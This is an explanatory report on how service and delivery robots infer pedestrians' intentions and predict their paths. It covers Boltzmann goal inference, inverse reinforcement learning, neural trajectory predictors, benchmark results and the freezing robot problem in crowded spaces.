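# How Robots Infer Human Intentions to Move Safely Among People, and Where the Inference Fails

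## What does a robot have to work out about the people around it?

Social navigation is robot movement that takes account of people's comfort and expectations as well as collisions and speed. It matters for delivery robots on pavements, carts in hospital corridors and machines that share a workspace with staff. These robots act on guesses about a person's intentions, such as where the person is heading, which path they plan to take, or whether they plan to yield. Many of these guesses depend on human motion prediction, which uses people's past positions to estimate where they will be over the next few seconds.

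### One corridor, four estimates

For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) used room dividers to build a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long in a University of Michigan laboratory. A participant walked back and forth, putting coloured stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way at 0.33 m/s, so they always met head-on. If they started from opposite ends and the person walked at 1.2 m/s, they would meet in just under four seconds. In that time, the robot needs to estimate where the person is going, what path they will take, how willing they are to yield and how much space they want.

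The robot can easily tell that the person is going to the far easel, because there is nowhere else to go, but knowing this barely helps. In a station hall with six exits, the robot would have to infer the destination from the person's first steps, often with a Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain. Even a perfect answer would leave open which side the person will pass on. Goyal and colleagues found the same problem when they studied what a robot's own motion should reveal to the person. They tested five controllers with 45 people. People changed speed most abruptly around the controller that made the robot's destination as obvious as possible, and some complained that it "ignored my location".

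Just as the person needed to know the robot's path, the robot needs to know whether the person will go left or right, and how fast. One of the five controllers estimated this as it drove by comparing the person's track so far with a route down the left and a route down the right. It assigned each a probability and steered for the side the person seemed less likely to take. Participants rated its competence 5.66 out of 9, compared with 5.05 for a controller that picked a side at random and stuck to it. They came from a university population, with an average age of 22 and some familiarity with robots, so other people might react differently.

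When both parties want the same side, one has to give way. Two people usually settle this within about a second, as Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*. One slows a little, and the other takes that as a sign of intent and steps aside. A robot that measures only the free gap misses these signals. In their simulation, a robot at a corridor junction could flash a light to ask people to make way whenever the gap fell below 1.15 m. In some runs the gap was also narrowed by suitcases, which could not respond to the light. Over 100 runs, the robot got through 63% of the time when it had used the light and 84% of the time when it had not, because it had used the light more often when luggage was in the way. Once Baldo and colleagues corrected for the luggage, they found that the light helped. Their simulated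 pedestrians always obeyed it, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real people would. It does show that a robot can't determine from the width of a gap alone whether a person is willing to yield.

### How much room a person wants

The standard figures for personal space come from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word proxemics in 1963 for the study of the distances people keep from one another and what they mean. He described four zones.

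| Zone | Distance from the person | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.46 m | embracing, touching, whispering |
| Personal | 0.46 to 1.2 m | good friends and family |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.7 m | acquaintances |
| Public | beyond 3.7 m | public speaking |

Hall meant the figures to gauge how distance affects communication. He did not expect them to match behaviour exactly, and he thought they varied with culture. Roboticists have mostly adopted two of the boundaries, which *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) rounds to 0.45 m and 1.2 m.

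A robot can't follow such a rule in the Michigan hallway, which is 2 m wide. The robot is about 0.34 m wide. If the person's shoulders take up 0.5 m and the two keep to opposite walls, the gap between them is 2 − 0.34 − 0.5 = 1.16 m, so the robot has to enter the person's personal zone however well it predicts their movements. It therefore has to estimate how much closeness this person will accept in this place. Francis and colleagues note that acceptable distances shrink in a narrow corridor or a lift, and that a delivery robot should arguably keep further away than a robot acting as a guide.

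### From forecast to movement

A robot repeatedly senses where people are, predicts where they will be, plans its own motion, and moves.

Sensing was unusually good in the Michigan study because participants wore helmets tracked by a motion-capture system. A robot on a pavement has only its own cameras and other sensors. Goyal and colleagues predicted people's movement with a constant-velocity model, which assumes a person will keep their current speed and direction. This is about the simplest forecast in which the person moves at all.

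The robot planned its movements using model predictive control. In this method, a robot compares possible movements over the next few seconds, takes only the first step of the one it selects, then plans again with new information. In the hallway, the robot looked ahead ten steps of 0.3 s, or three seconds in all. It replanned 20 times a second, sampling 250 possible trajectories each time, so at 0.33 m/s it travelled less than 2 cm between plans.

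To compare plans the robot needs a cost. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, give a typical one:

J = a_g·J_g + a_d·J_d + a_o·J_o

Here J_g grows with the distance left to the robot's goal, J_d grows as the robot intrudes on people's personal space, and J_o penalises leaving the permitted area. The weights a_g, a_d and a_o set how much each term matters. Calculating J_d requires a forecast of human motion, because whether the robot would crowd people depends on where they will be.

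A robot that replans constantly can correct a small, momentary forecasting error a fraction of a second later, when it makes its next observation. Replanning helps much less when the same error recurs at every update. Stratton and colleagues describe a model that underestimates how fast someone is walking. The robot plans as though it had time to pass in front of the person, sets off, and ends up blocking their path.

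### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a forecast is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the predicted period. For a forecast of T steps,

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_t − s*_t‖

where s_t is the predicted position at step t and s*_t is the actual one.

A woman walks down a corridor at 1 m/s. A constant-velocity model predicts that she will be 1 m, 2 m and 3 m further along after one, two and three seconds. She keeps that forward pace but drifts left, so at those times she is 0.2 m, 0.5 m and 0.8 m from her predicted positions. The average displacement error (ADE) is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5 m.

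Suppose she stays on the line but slows down, so that she has covered only 0.8 m, 1.5 m and 2.2 m. The errors are again 0.2 m, 0.5 m and 0.8 m, so the ADE is still 0.5 m. But the two mistakes are very different for an oncoming robot about to pass on her left. In the first case she is walking into its path, while in the second the robot has slightly more time than it expected.

Real errors are often larger than half a metre. Stratton and colleagues had 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse, work in pairs to build towers of blocks in a 3.5 m square while a robot drove among them. For forecasts 4.8 s ahead, the constant-velocity model had an ADE of 1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse, while assuming that everyone would stand still gave 1.44 m and 1.25 m. An average error of about a metre is half the width of the hallway in the opening example, though people turning between worktables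 are harder to forecast than people walking straight down a corridor.

### Predicting a person and respecting one

A robot can forecast a person's path correctly and still cut across it. If the weight a_d in the cost function above is zero, the forecast has no effect on the plan, however accurate it is. The robot will take the shortest path to its goal, and the person will have to stop or swerve. Somebody has to decide, separately from the prediction, how much the person's convenience matters relative to a shorter path for the robot.

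In the outdoor-style trials of *HumAIN* (2026), a small wheeled robot had to reach a point 10 m ahead while a person approached from the front or crossed its route. The standard planners used for comparison tended to hold a straight line to the goal and often failed to yield in time. A planner may do this because it forecast the person's movement wrongly, or because nothing in its objective made yielding worthwhile, a problem that better prediction would not fix. The trials do not show which cause was responsible.

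Respecting a person does not always mean giving way to them, either. Francis and colleagues use the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than arriving. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps improves. Out of discussions at a 2022 symposium they drew eight principles:

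- Safety: do no harm to people, other robots or the surroundings.
- Comfort: cause no annoyance or stress, for instance through jittery motion or by cutting people off.
- Legibility: move so that others can tell what the robot intends, or announce it, as restaurant staff call "corner" at a blind turn.
- Politeness: be considerate, in movement and in signals such as "excuse me".
- Social competency: follow local conventions, such as which side to pass on.
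- Agent understanding: predict and accommodate what others are doing, which includes noticing that two people are in conversation before driving between them.
- Proactivity: take the initiative when everyone is waiting, or when two walkers keep dodging to the same side.
- Contextual appropriateness: behave as the place and task require, so that a robot drives more slowly in a nursery than in an office of the same shape.

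Avoiding collisions is only part of the first of these. Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as quantities for the robot to optimise alongside its task, with context setting the weight on each. In theory, that fits the cost function well. But comfort is harder to measure than collisions, which an engineer can count, because it is by definition about how people react. Measuring it generally means asking them or watching what they do.

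### From museum guides to pavements

Some of the earliest evidence on how the public treats a moving robot comes from RHINO, a tour guide that spent six days in the Deutsches Museum Bonn in May 1997. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that RHINO drove 18.6 km in 47 hours and guided more than 2,000 visitors. It had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. The causes were hardware faults, gaps in the map and one software failure in which the robot lost track of its position.

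RHINO treated a person in its way as an obstacle missing from its map. It slowed down and blew its horn, then looked for a way round. If the blockage lasted more than a few seconds, it turned away and took a different route. This method took some account of people but predicted very little of what they would do, and visitors soon found that they could interfere with it. Some liked the horn and kept stepping in front of the robot to hear it. Others blocked it for long periods or tried to drive it towards a staircase. Burgard and colleagues concluded that a robot's safety must not depend on people cooperating. One of the eight test scenarios in *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) covers this problem with a "curious person" who follows the robot and gets in its way.

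RHINO's successor, MINERVA, worked for two weeks in a Smithsonian museum. It covered more than 44 km and reached 1.63 m/s, faster than most people walk (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000, *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*). By then, HelpMate robots were carrying food and other items through the corridors of dozens of hospitals.

The market is now much larger. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Not all of these robots have to infer what people intend. Stratton and colleagues note that mobile robots are common in warehouses, but concerns about safety and efficiency still stop people and robots from moving freely in the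 same areas. Companies sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025. The federation describes most of their uses as specialised, and many still need a remote human operator.

Pavements have no such separation. The American company Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 delivery robots on them by August 2026, and its hospital robot Moxi was working in Chicago and Los Angeles, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市* (商傳媒, 2026). In early December, Serve extended its deliveries to three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*). In Britain, the food platform Deliveroo announced in October that robots from Coco Robotics would start in London's Canary Wharf that month. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026)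 lists Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees, Nottingham and Trafford as the next locations.

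## How does a robot infer where a person is heading?

A robot in a hall with several exits can use different methods to estimate which one a person is heading for. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri et al., 2019) sorts methods for predicting human movement into three families. Physics-based methods project a person's current motion forward, as the constant-velocity model does. Pattern-based methods learn from recordings how people tend to move. Planning-based methods assume the person has a destination and model how they would get there, so they are the most direct way to infer an intention.

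### From footsteps to destinations

A planning-based method needs a rule for how someone with a given goal would walk. Hardly anyone follows the shortest path exactly, so the rule has to leave room for steps that are slightly off course. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | g) = exp(β·Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′, g))

- P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a, such as a step in a particular direction.
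- Q(a, g) is the value of that action to someone with that goal.
- β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, whatever the goal. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all of the probability.
- The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this model for a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person was walking. To calculate Q, they add the length of the person's step to the straight-line distance from the end of the step to the goal, then make the sum negative. A step that wastes distance therefore has a lower Q and a lower probability.

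The formula gives the probability of a step when the goal is known. The robot has the opposite problem, because it sees the step and wants to know the goal. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) · P(g)

P(g) is the robot's belief in a goal before the step, and P(g | a) is its belief afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot calculates the right-hand side for each goal, then divides each result by the total so that its beliefs add up to 1.

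Suppose a person stands at (0, 0), with distances in metres. Door A is at (4, 3) and door B is at (4, −3), so each is 5 m away. The person can step 1 m towards A, 1 m towards B, or 1 m straight back. A step towards B ends 4.82 m from door A, so someone who took it on the way to A would walk 5.82 m instead of 5 m.

| Step | Total path to door A | Probability if heading for A, β = 1 | Probability if heading for A, β = 5 |
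|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m towards A | 5.00 m | 0.62 | 0.983 |
| 1 m towards B | 5.82 m | 0.28 | 0.017 |
| 1 m straight back | 6.83 m | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

The doors are mirror images, so if β = 1, someone heading for B has a 0.28 chance of stepping towards A. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each door. When it sees a step towards A, its belief in A becomes

(0.5 × 0.62) / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.28) ≈ 0.69

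With β = 5, the same step raises the belief to about 0.98. The robot repeats the calculation after every step, starting from its latest belief. With β = 1, a second metre towards A raises the belief to about 0.86.

The starting belief also affects the result. If nine people in ten leave by door B, the robot should begin with a belief of 0.1 in A. One step towards A then raises it to 0.20 if β = 1 and to 0.87 if β = 5.

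Neither value of β is obviously right. With β = 1, the model predicts that a person heading for door A will step straight back one time in ten, which real walkers hardly ever do. With β = 5, it predicts that they will almost never step back, but a single sidestep around a puddle can make the robot conclude that the person has chosen the other door. Fisac and colleagues treated β as a measure of confidence in the model and had the robot re-estimate it while watching the person.

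To plan its own path, the robot must turn these beliefs into predictions of where the person will be. For each goal, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of every possible next step, then of every step after that. The robot weights each goal's forecasts by its belief in that goal. After the person takes one step towards A, the chance that the next step also goes towards A is about 0.53 if β = 1 and 0.98 if β = 5. Raising β from 1 to 5 thus narrows the forecast from a wide spread of possible positions to a narrow track.

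Psychologists' models of how people infer one another's intentions use the same rule. But *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) argues that people in complicated situations can't consider every plan that might lead to a goal, so they consider a few that are easy to predict.

### Learning what walkers care about

People prefer short paths, but they also keep away from walls and other people and avoid sudden changes of speed. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of people walking to estimate how much each of these preferences matters, so an engineer doesn't have to guess. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) traces the idea to Kalman and dates its current formulation to 2000.

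The method describes each path by its features, which are measurable properties such as travel time or closeness to other people. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a path is the negative of the weighted sum of its features. The method then looks for weights that make the model's paths resemble the recorded ones on average.

Suppose people crossing a hall can either walk 10 m and brush past a stranger, or walk 12 m and keep clear. In the recordings, 20% brush past. Let each metre of walking carry a penalty of 1, and let w be the unknown penalty for brushing past someone. With w = 0, the model predicts that 88% will take the short route, which is too many, so w has to rise. At w = 2 the two routes have equal penalties and the share is 50%. At about w = 3.4 it falls to 20%, matching the recordings. On this scale, these walkers dislike brushing past a stranger about as much as walking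 an extra 3.4 m. A real system adjusts many weights like w at once in the same way.

Matching averages does not settle the answer, because many different models can produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the model with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. The result has a familiar form:

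P(path) = exp(−θ·f(path)) / Z

Here f is the list of features, θ is the list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to whole paths instead of single steps. Ziebart and colleagues developed it for driving and navigation data and used it to infer destinations from partly completed journeys.

A year later, *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to people on foot. The model assigns penalties to features of the surroundings rather than to particular places. If walkers dislike squeezing past furniture, for example, the model can still use that preference after someone moves the furniture, or in a different building. The robot could then plan routes that balanced its travel time against the disruption to pedestrians.

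In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues extended this work to several people walking at once, building on earlier papers with Kuderer. Their features covered travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to people and obstacles. They also learned weights for choices that change the whole shape of a path, such as which side to pass on and whether to walk through the middle of a group.

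Kretzschmar and colleagues infer a person's destination by applying Bayes' rule to the path the person has taken so far. For each candidate destination, the model compares the routes there that begin with that path against all the routes there from the person's starting point. A destination becomes less probable if the path so far would be an inefficient way to start toward it. The two-door example uses the same method, but applies it one step at a time and counts only distance.

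The training data came from recording four people for an hour in a room of about 11 m by 8 m. They read and memorised newspaper articles at numbered spots, then all moved on at a signal, so they repeatedly had to avoid one another while thinking about something else. The learned model predicted their movements more accurately than the social force model, which treats people as if their goals pulled them and obstacles pushed them away. Ten judges watched animations of real and simulated walkers, and judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the learned model's animations and 35% of the social force model's.

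These results give little evidence of how well the method infers a destination. In the prediction tests, Kretzschmar and colleagues gave every model each person's last recorded position as the target. Their trials with a robotic wheelchair also assumed known destinations. The experiments therefore tested how well the model could fill in the route to a given destination.

Recordings of pedestrians are expensive to collect, but the method can learn from little data. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) reports accurate predictions at a busy university intersection after training on only a few recorded paths. Its method also had lower errors than a version that treated each pedestrian separately.

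### Networks that produce several futures

Most recent predictors are neural networks that learn from recorded tracks, usually without an explicit reward. They differ mainly in how they process past movement and generate predictions.

A recurrent network reads a person's positions one at a time and updates an internal summary after each. It then uses the summary to predict future positions, also one at a time. Social-LSTM, an influential example from 2016, lets the summaries of nearby people affect one another.

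A transformer can compare all the observed moments and all the people in the scene at once, and it learns how much weight to give each when making a forecast. *ART* (2026), one such transformer, was tested on basketball players as well as pedestrians.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it over many small steps into a plausible path. Different noise leads to a different path. The diffusion model in *Agent-Centric Social Trajectory Prediction* (2026) generates a forecast in 50 steps.

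Predicting several paths helps because a single forecast can fall between two real possibilities. If half the people at a junction turn left and half turn right, the single forecast with the smallest average squared error goes straight ahead, where nobody walks. A set of forecasts can include both turns.

Some networks do predict goals explicitly. Yu, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Understanding Interaction as You Need*, trained a network to produce a heat map of where a person might be at the end of the forecast, based on their past track and a labelled image of the scene. The method takes the most probable point as one possible goal, then groups other likely points into clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as another. A second network then generates a path to each goal.

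The standard test uses two video collections, ETH and UCY, filmed in five scenes such as university campuses and shopping streets. As *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) describes, a predictor is given 3.2 s of a person's movement and forecasts the next 4.8 s. If it can generate several futures, researchers usually draw 20 and score only the one closest to what the person did. A predictor can therefore score well when only one of its 20 forecasts is accurate. Because a robot has to act before it knows which one is right, the score may overstate how useful the forecasts are.

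### Why a straight line was hard to beat

The constant-velocity model needs no training and uses only the last two observed positions. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared it with neural networks on the ETH and UCY scenes, which contain 1,950 pedestrians. Each network trained on four scenes and made predictions for the fifth. With one forecast per person, the constant-velocity model had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 m and 0.45 m for the two best networks.

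The result was less clear for predictors that generate several possible paths. Schöller and colleagues had the constant-velocity model make 20 predictions by randomly varying the walking direction. Its error fell to 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN, a leading network of the time. But Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes, and its average error was higher because it did badly in the other two.

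The networks did poorly in the hotel scene partly because of how the scenes were laid out. In the coordinates of the recordings, most people in the hotel scene walked vertically, while most people in the other four walked horizontally. The networks had learned the horizontal pattern and wrongly applied it to the hotel scene. A simple network had an error of 1.59 m there, compared with 0.27 m for the constant-velocity model. When Schöller and colleagues trained the same network on relative movements and randomly rotated the tracks, its error fell to 0.30 m.

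The networks also gained little from a person's earlier movements or the positions of neighbours. A person's latest movement accounted for 68% of the influence on one network's forecast and 80% on another's, and cutting the history down to that movement made neither network less accurate. Adding the past tracks of the 12 nearest neighbours increased the simple network's error from 0.42 m to 0.47 m. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, its error was still 0.44 m.

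Schöller and colleagues concluded that, at least in these scenes, most pedestrians' paths are little influenced by the people around them. But the networks may instead have been too weak to use the information about neighbors. One network predicted a path straight into a group of people standing still, even though its input included their exact future positions.

The constant-velocity model's lead was also small. Its error was 0.39 m, compared with 0.40 m to 0.42 m for the networks after the corrections to training. The scoring may have lowered all of these errors, because it included people who left the scene after only two predicted steps, and short forecasts tend to have smaller errors. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 0.52 m for the constant-velocity model on the same benchmark. Small differences between papers are therefore weak evidence that one predictor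 is better than another.

Within a single comparison, newer networks have moved well ahead. Zhao and colleagues list these errors for the best of 20 forecasts:

| Predictor | ADE on ETH and UCY |
|---|---|
| Social-LSTM (2016) | 0.77 m |
| Social GAN (2018) | 0.61 m |
| Constant velocity with random changes of direction | 0.47 m |
| Trajectron++ (2020) | 0.31 m |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.20 m |

MoFlow is closely related to diffusion models. Its error is less than half that of the constant-velocity model, so Schöller and colleagues' result no longer holds for the best predictors on this benchmark.

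The advantage was much smaller in unfamiliar places. Zhao and colleagues took predictors trained on ETH and UCY and tested them on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians from above in other scenes. In one set of these tests, MoFlow's average error was 17.3 pixels, compared with 16.3 for constant velocity with random changes of direction. MoFlow still predicted the final position better, with an error of 27.6 pixels against 31.8. Trajectron++ did far worse than either, with an average error of 46.8 pixels, but another network, EigenTrajectory, did better than both, with 14.5.

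Zhao and colleagues' predictions had a still lower average error, 12.6 pixels. They had a language model write short prediction programs, test them on recorded walks and revise the best ones. One of these programs makes 20 forecasts, half of them variations on walking straight ahead. The rest cover curved paths, avoiding other people, and slowing down. During development, the plain straight-line forecast was the closest of the 20 far more often than any other. In one batch it was closest 67 times, compared with 10 times for the next forecast on the list.

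*Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi, 2026) is more relevant to a robot that needs a single forecast. It presents a network small enough to run on a robot's onboard computer. The paper reports an error of 0.29 m on ETH and UCY with one forecast per person, although one caption describes the plotted path as the best of several samples. It does not compare the network with the constant-velocity model. The network followed straight walks closely but predicted too gentle a curve when people turned sharply.

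An average over all walks can hide errors like these. *SceneAware* (2025) therefore sorts the benchmark's walks into straight, turning, highly variable and circling paths, and scores each group separately. A robot about to cross someone's path especially needs to predict turns, since a straight-line forecast predicts the rest fairly well.

Assuming that a person will keep walking in a straight line also becomes less reliable the further ahead a robot predicts. Someone crossing a lobby may walk straight for five seconds and still leave by a door that isn't straight ahead. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that learns common routes and the points where people switch between them. On average, its forecasts included the person's true final destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a constant-velocity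 model.

### What legs, heads and eyes add

If a longer record of someone's positions adds little, better forecasts need a different kind of information, possibly from the person's body. *HumAIN* cites studies of human movement suggesting that people reveal where they are going through their posture, head direction and gait. A person may begin to turn their body before their path changes, and a predictor that uses only their position will miss that cue.

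In *Legs Over Arms*, Le, Song and Xiao (2026) tested which parts of the body are most useful for predicting where a person will go. They used JRDB, a collection of recordings made by a mobile robot indoors and in pedestrian areas. A transformer received two seconds of each person's movement and predicted six possible paths for the next four seconds. They then added the three-dimensional positions of points on the body, such as hips, knees and ankles, to the transformer's input.

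| Information given to the predictor | ADE, best of six paths | ADE, most likely path |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions only | 0.39 m | 0.71 m |
| Positions and upper body | 0.38 m | 0.83 m |
| Positions and whole body | 0.37 m | 0.68 m |
| Positions and legs | 0.34 m | 0.61 m |

Leg information alone was more useful than information about the whole body, and reduced the best-of-six error by 13%. The last column is closer to the error a robot would get if it relied on one forecast. With leg information, that error was still 0.61 m, almost twice the best-of-six figure.

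The three-dimensional body positions came from fitting a model of the human body to the recordings, which may be too slow for a moving robot. Two-dimensional positions from ordinary images are easier to obtain, but on JRDB they reduced the error only from 0.42 m to 0.41 m. Le and colleagues suggest the improvement was small partly because JRDB's camera often cut off the legs of people close to the robot.

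They also drove a robot with a better-placed panoramic camera through crowded university canteens and hallways. Adding two-dimensional body positions reduced the error there by 7%, from 1.10 m to 1.02 m. That was still more than twice the error on JRDB, so the change of setting mattered far more than the extra body information.

Eye movements can show what someone is paying attention to before they act. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) recorded people in virtual reality as they shared a space with automated shuttles. Gaze data improved forecasts of where people would walk, even when the predictor already had information about the shuttle's approach and behavior. The gain depended on the angle of approach. At acute angles, head direction could not fully replace gaze, because people can move their eyes without turning their heads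 by the same amount.

A robot would find gaze much harder to measure. Virtual-reality equipment measures it at the eye, whereas a robot has to estimate it from a distance, often from the side or behind. *EgoTraj* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its predictors forecast a walker's path using data from the walker's own headset, including gaze and the surrounding scene. The best transformer had an error of 0.19 m, compared with 0.20 m for a plainer one, but both relied on headset data that a robot's own cameras would not provide.

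### What the methods take for granted

Goal inference with Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the goals on the robot's list. Suppose the two-door example also has a drinks machine at (2.4, 1.8), directly between the person and door A, and the machine is not on the list. Someone going to the machine takes the same first steps as someone leaving by door A. With β = 5, the robot's belief in A is above 0.99 after two steps. It predicts that the person will walk 2 m past the machine to the door, but they stop at the machine.

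Unusual behaviour may not reveal the problem. If the person steps straight back, the step is an equally poor way to reach either door, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.5 for each, whatever the value of β. The robot treats the person as undecided between A and B, when they may be leaving by neither.

Fisac and colleagues note that predictions can fail, for example, because the person's destination is unknown or because the robot has not noticed an obstacle. The reward can be wrong even when the list of goals is complete. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) warns that a reward that misstates a person's intent can make predictions both wrong and overconfident.

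Yu and colleagues use heat maps instead of a fixed list of goals, so any point in the scene can become a goal. But the network learns from recorded walks which points are likely, and the method discards any point whose probability is less than 1% of the highest on the map. If nobody in the recordings stopped at anything like a drinks machine, the network may give the machine a probability below that cutoff.

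Even without a list of goals, these methods need people to behave in an orderly way. Rudenko and colleagues assume that people move purposefully and close to optimally. They note that this assumption is typical because prediction would be much harder, or even impossible to define properly, without it. It fits a commuter crossing a station better than someone who is lost, playing, or looking at their phone.

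Learned predictors also depend on the people around the robot resembling those in their data, and some datasets include very few people. Kretzschmar and colleagues' main recordings show four people. Al-Tawil and colleagues prepared 145 overlapping segments of camera recordings for training and validation, all showing the same person. Larger datasets include more people but can still leave out some ways of moving entirely. A predictor that has learned to use cues from people's legs as they walk, for example, may get little useful information from someone in a wheelchair.

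## What changes when people react to the robot?

Most forecasts treat a person's path as independent of what the robot does. This does little harm in a nearly empty hall, but people in a tight space make room for one another. A robot whose forecasts leave this out can calculate that every path is blocked.

### The freezing robot problem

A person walks towards a robot down the middle of a 3 m wide corridor. The robot predicts that they will stay in the middle, but the standard deviation of their sideways position grows by 0.3 m for every second it looks ahead. The robot avoids the band within two standard deviations of the predicted position, where it estimates the person has about a 95% chance of being.

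| Look-ahead | Standard deviation | Band on each side of the person | Free space left on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 s | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 3 s | 0.9 m | 1.8 m | none |

At two seconds, the gap is too small for the Michigan hallway robot, which is about 0.34 m wide. At three seconds, the band is wider than the corridor. The robot stops, even though the person will take up only about half a metre of the corridor's width.

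*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot halts or takes needless detours. The detours can also be dangerous. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a robot that hit a cafeteria wall while avoiding the people in front of it.

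The obvious remedy is to narrow the band. Some researchers tried to do this with more detailed models of how each person walks. Du Toit and Burdick instead kept the uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, because they expected the robot to replan before the error could grow. If the band stays at 0.3 m on each side, the robot in the example has 1.2 m of free space to its left and right, so it can pass.

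### Why perfect forecasts do not cure it

Trautman and Krause argued that this remedy works only in sparse crowds. Suppose the robot knows exactly where each person will walk, and judges a plan by its length and whether it runs into anyone. Each extra person takes up floor space and frees none, so the best plan can only stay the same or get worse. With enough people in a fixed area, no clear route remains. Uncertainty about where people will walk makes the problem worse, because the robot has to avoid more of the floor for each person.

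Even a few people can block a robot's path if they walk side by side. Suppose three people, each 0.5 m wide, walk down the 3 m corridor evenly spaced. They leave four gaps of 0.375 m, all too narrow for a robot 0.5 m wide. If the person on the left moves 0.2 m towards the wall and the other two move 0.2 m the other way, the gap between them widens to 0.775 m, and the robot can pass. People routinely make room for each other this way, but if the robot predicts that all three will keep walking straight ahead, its prediction will not include this gap.

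In this argument, a "perfect" forecast means only knowing paths that are fixed before the robot chooses its own. The conclusion doesn't apply to a forecast that includes people's reactions, which is the kind Trautman and Krause wanted. The argument also doesn't establish the crowd density at which freezing starts, which only experiments can determine.

A planner can account for reactions by predicting how people would respond to each path the robot might take. Trautman rejects this because the robot would plan as if it could control the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. That objection is strongest when the model predicts that everyone will give way. A model could also include people who hold their course, and the planner could penalize paths that make others detour. Trautman instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths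 together.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, here the paths that someone might walk. It assigns high probability to smooth paths that fit the positions observed so far, and engineers can add a destination by treating it as an observation of the path's end. Trautman and Krause start with a separate Gaussian process for each person and one for the robot. They then multiply these forecasts by a term that penalises closeness:

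p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) · … · p(f_n | z_n)

ψ = Π [1 − α·exp(−d² / 2h²)]

- f_R is the robot's path, and f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people.
- z stands for the observations so far, and z_1 for those of the first person.
- d is the distance between two members of the crowd at one moment. The product Π runs over every pair and every future moment.
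- h sets how far the penalty reaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength.
- Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The thesis and the later conference paper both print this formula with d instead of d², but the caption to the thesis's plot of the function has d². The squared version is probably intended, because the units cancel in d²/h² but not in d/h².

With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 m, two people on the same spot contribute a factor of 0.01. The factor rises to 0.40 at half a metre, 0.87 at one metre and 0.99 at a metre and a half. If two people stay half a metre apart for three time steps, their joint probability is therefore multiplied by 0.40³, or about 0.06.

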